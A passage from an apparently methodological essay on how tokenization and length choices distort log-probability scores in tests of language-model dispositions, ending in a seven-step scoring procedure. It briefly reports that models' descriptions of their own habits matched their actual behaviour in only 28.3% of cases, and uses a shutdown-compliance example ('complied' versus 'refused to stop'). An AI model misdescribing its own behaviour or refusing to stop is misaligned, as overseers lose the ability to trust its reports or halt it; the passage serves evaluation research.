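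The study's main results, the significant effects of fine-tuning on Llama, are much smaller, ranging from 0.064 to 0.192 per token. An error of 0.05 would matter here, but only if fine-tuning changed that error differently in the two models. That seems unlikely after one pass through 100 short passages, so I think these results are fairly safe from tokenization errors too.

A description of some behaviour can score highly even if the model doesn't behave that way. *AgentHabit* asked four models about their habits and scored the definition of each possible answer. The definition with the highest score matched the model's most common behaviour in only 28.3% of cases. Tokenization may have little to do with this, because describing a habit is a different task from acting on it.

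*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives models unfinished sentences and analyses how they complete them, instead of scoring fixed candidates. This works for both base models and assistants, and it removes the problems of unequal length and canonical scoring. However, a sentence that stops inside a token would still distort what the model writes.

No published study seems to have rescored a disposition test under a different tokenization choice. The closest evidence is Guo and colleagues' comparison of answer letters with and without a leading space on reading comprehension, and the TruthfulQA results in *Mind the Gap*. Tice and colleagues have released their models and questions, so a researcher could rescore their test, for example by ending the prompts in "Answer:" and scoring the letters with a leading space.

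### A scoring procedure

These steps would catch or reduce most of the errors in the table:

1. **Tokenize the prompt and candidate together.** Guo and colleagues show what can happen otherwise. When they tokenized the answers separately for Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, each answer began with an extra space marker. The program then reported a total probability of about 10⁻⁸ for answers that really had 93%, an error of 18 nats.

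2. **Check the cut for every candidate.** The tokens of the whole text must begin with the tokens of the prompt. If this fails for any candidate, Guo and colleagues' program records no result for the whole set. That is safer than a low score, which looks like data.

3. **End both candidates in the same way.** Complete sentences with a full stop are usually best. For bare words or numbers, include the probability that the answer ends there. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) scores totals from 0 to 24, and its rule multiplies each number's probability by the probability that no digit follows, so that "1" doesn't include "12".

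4. **Match the token counts and the key words.** " agreed to stop." is a better partner for " refused to stop." than " complied." is. The two sentences differ in one word, and with a token for each word they have four tokens each. Where possible, both key words should be single tokens in every tokenizer used.

5. **Report the sum and the mean per byte.** In the running example, " complied." leads by 2.0 nats on the sum. But it has 10 bytes and " refused to stop." has 17, so the means are −0.55 and −0.44, and refusal leads. When the two measures disagree, the result depends on how the researcher treats length, and readers should know that.

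6. **Change the wording.** Replace "complied" with "agreed" or "obeyed", and "refused" with "declined". Include some pairs in which the tokenizer splits the preferred word and some in which it splits the other one. If the margin follows the split and not the meaning, the tokenizer is the likely cause.

7. **Compare the margin with text that the model writes.** Sample many continuations of the same prompt and count how often each candidate appears, matching the text and ignoring the tokens. The counts include every tokenization automatically.

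For the last step, the model has to sample from its unaltered probabilities. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* samples its written answers with suitable settings: a temperature of 1 and no cutoff for improbable tokens. A lower temperature would make probable tokens even more frequent, so the counts would no longer match the scores. The prompt also has to end where the full text has a token boundary, because otherwise the samples are distorted in the same way as the scores. Sampling can't reveal the advantage a completion gets from being a single token, since that advantage also affects what the model writes.

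Sampling requires many samples when the candidates are improbable. In the running example, " complied." has a probability of 0.41% and " refused to stop." 0.055%. In 10,000 samples, the first would appear about 41 times and the second 5 or 6 times. The margin estimated from those counts would have a standard error of about 0.45 nats, which is small enough to confirm that " complied." is more probable but too large to detect a small distortion. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 nats would take about 206,000 samples.

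The check takes much less computation for answer letters, because one run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token. The researcher can add up the probabilities of the letters and see whether the most probable token is one of them. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, the prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model to predict how many readers out of 100 would get it right. The Qwen3 models usually started by answering the quoted question. The program still produced predictions from the tiny probabilities of the permitted numbers, but they were no better than chance. When the researchers started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about ", the numbers became probable and the predictions improved modestly.
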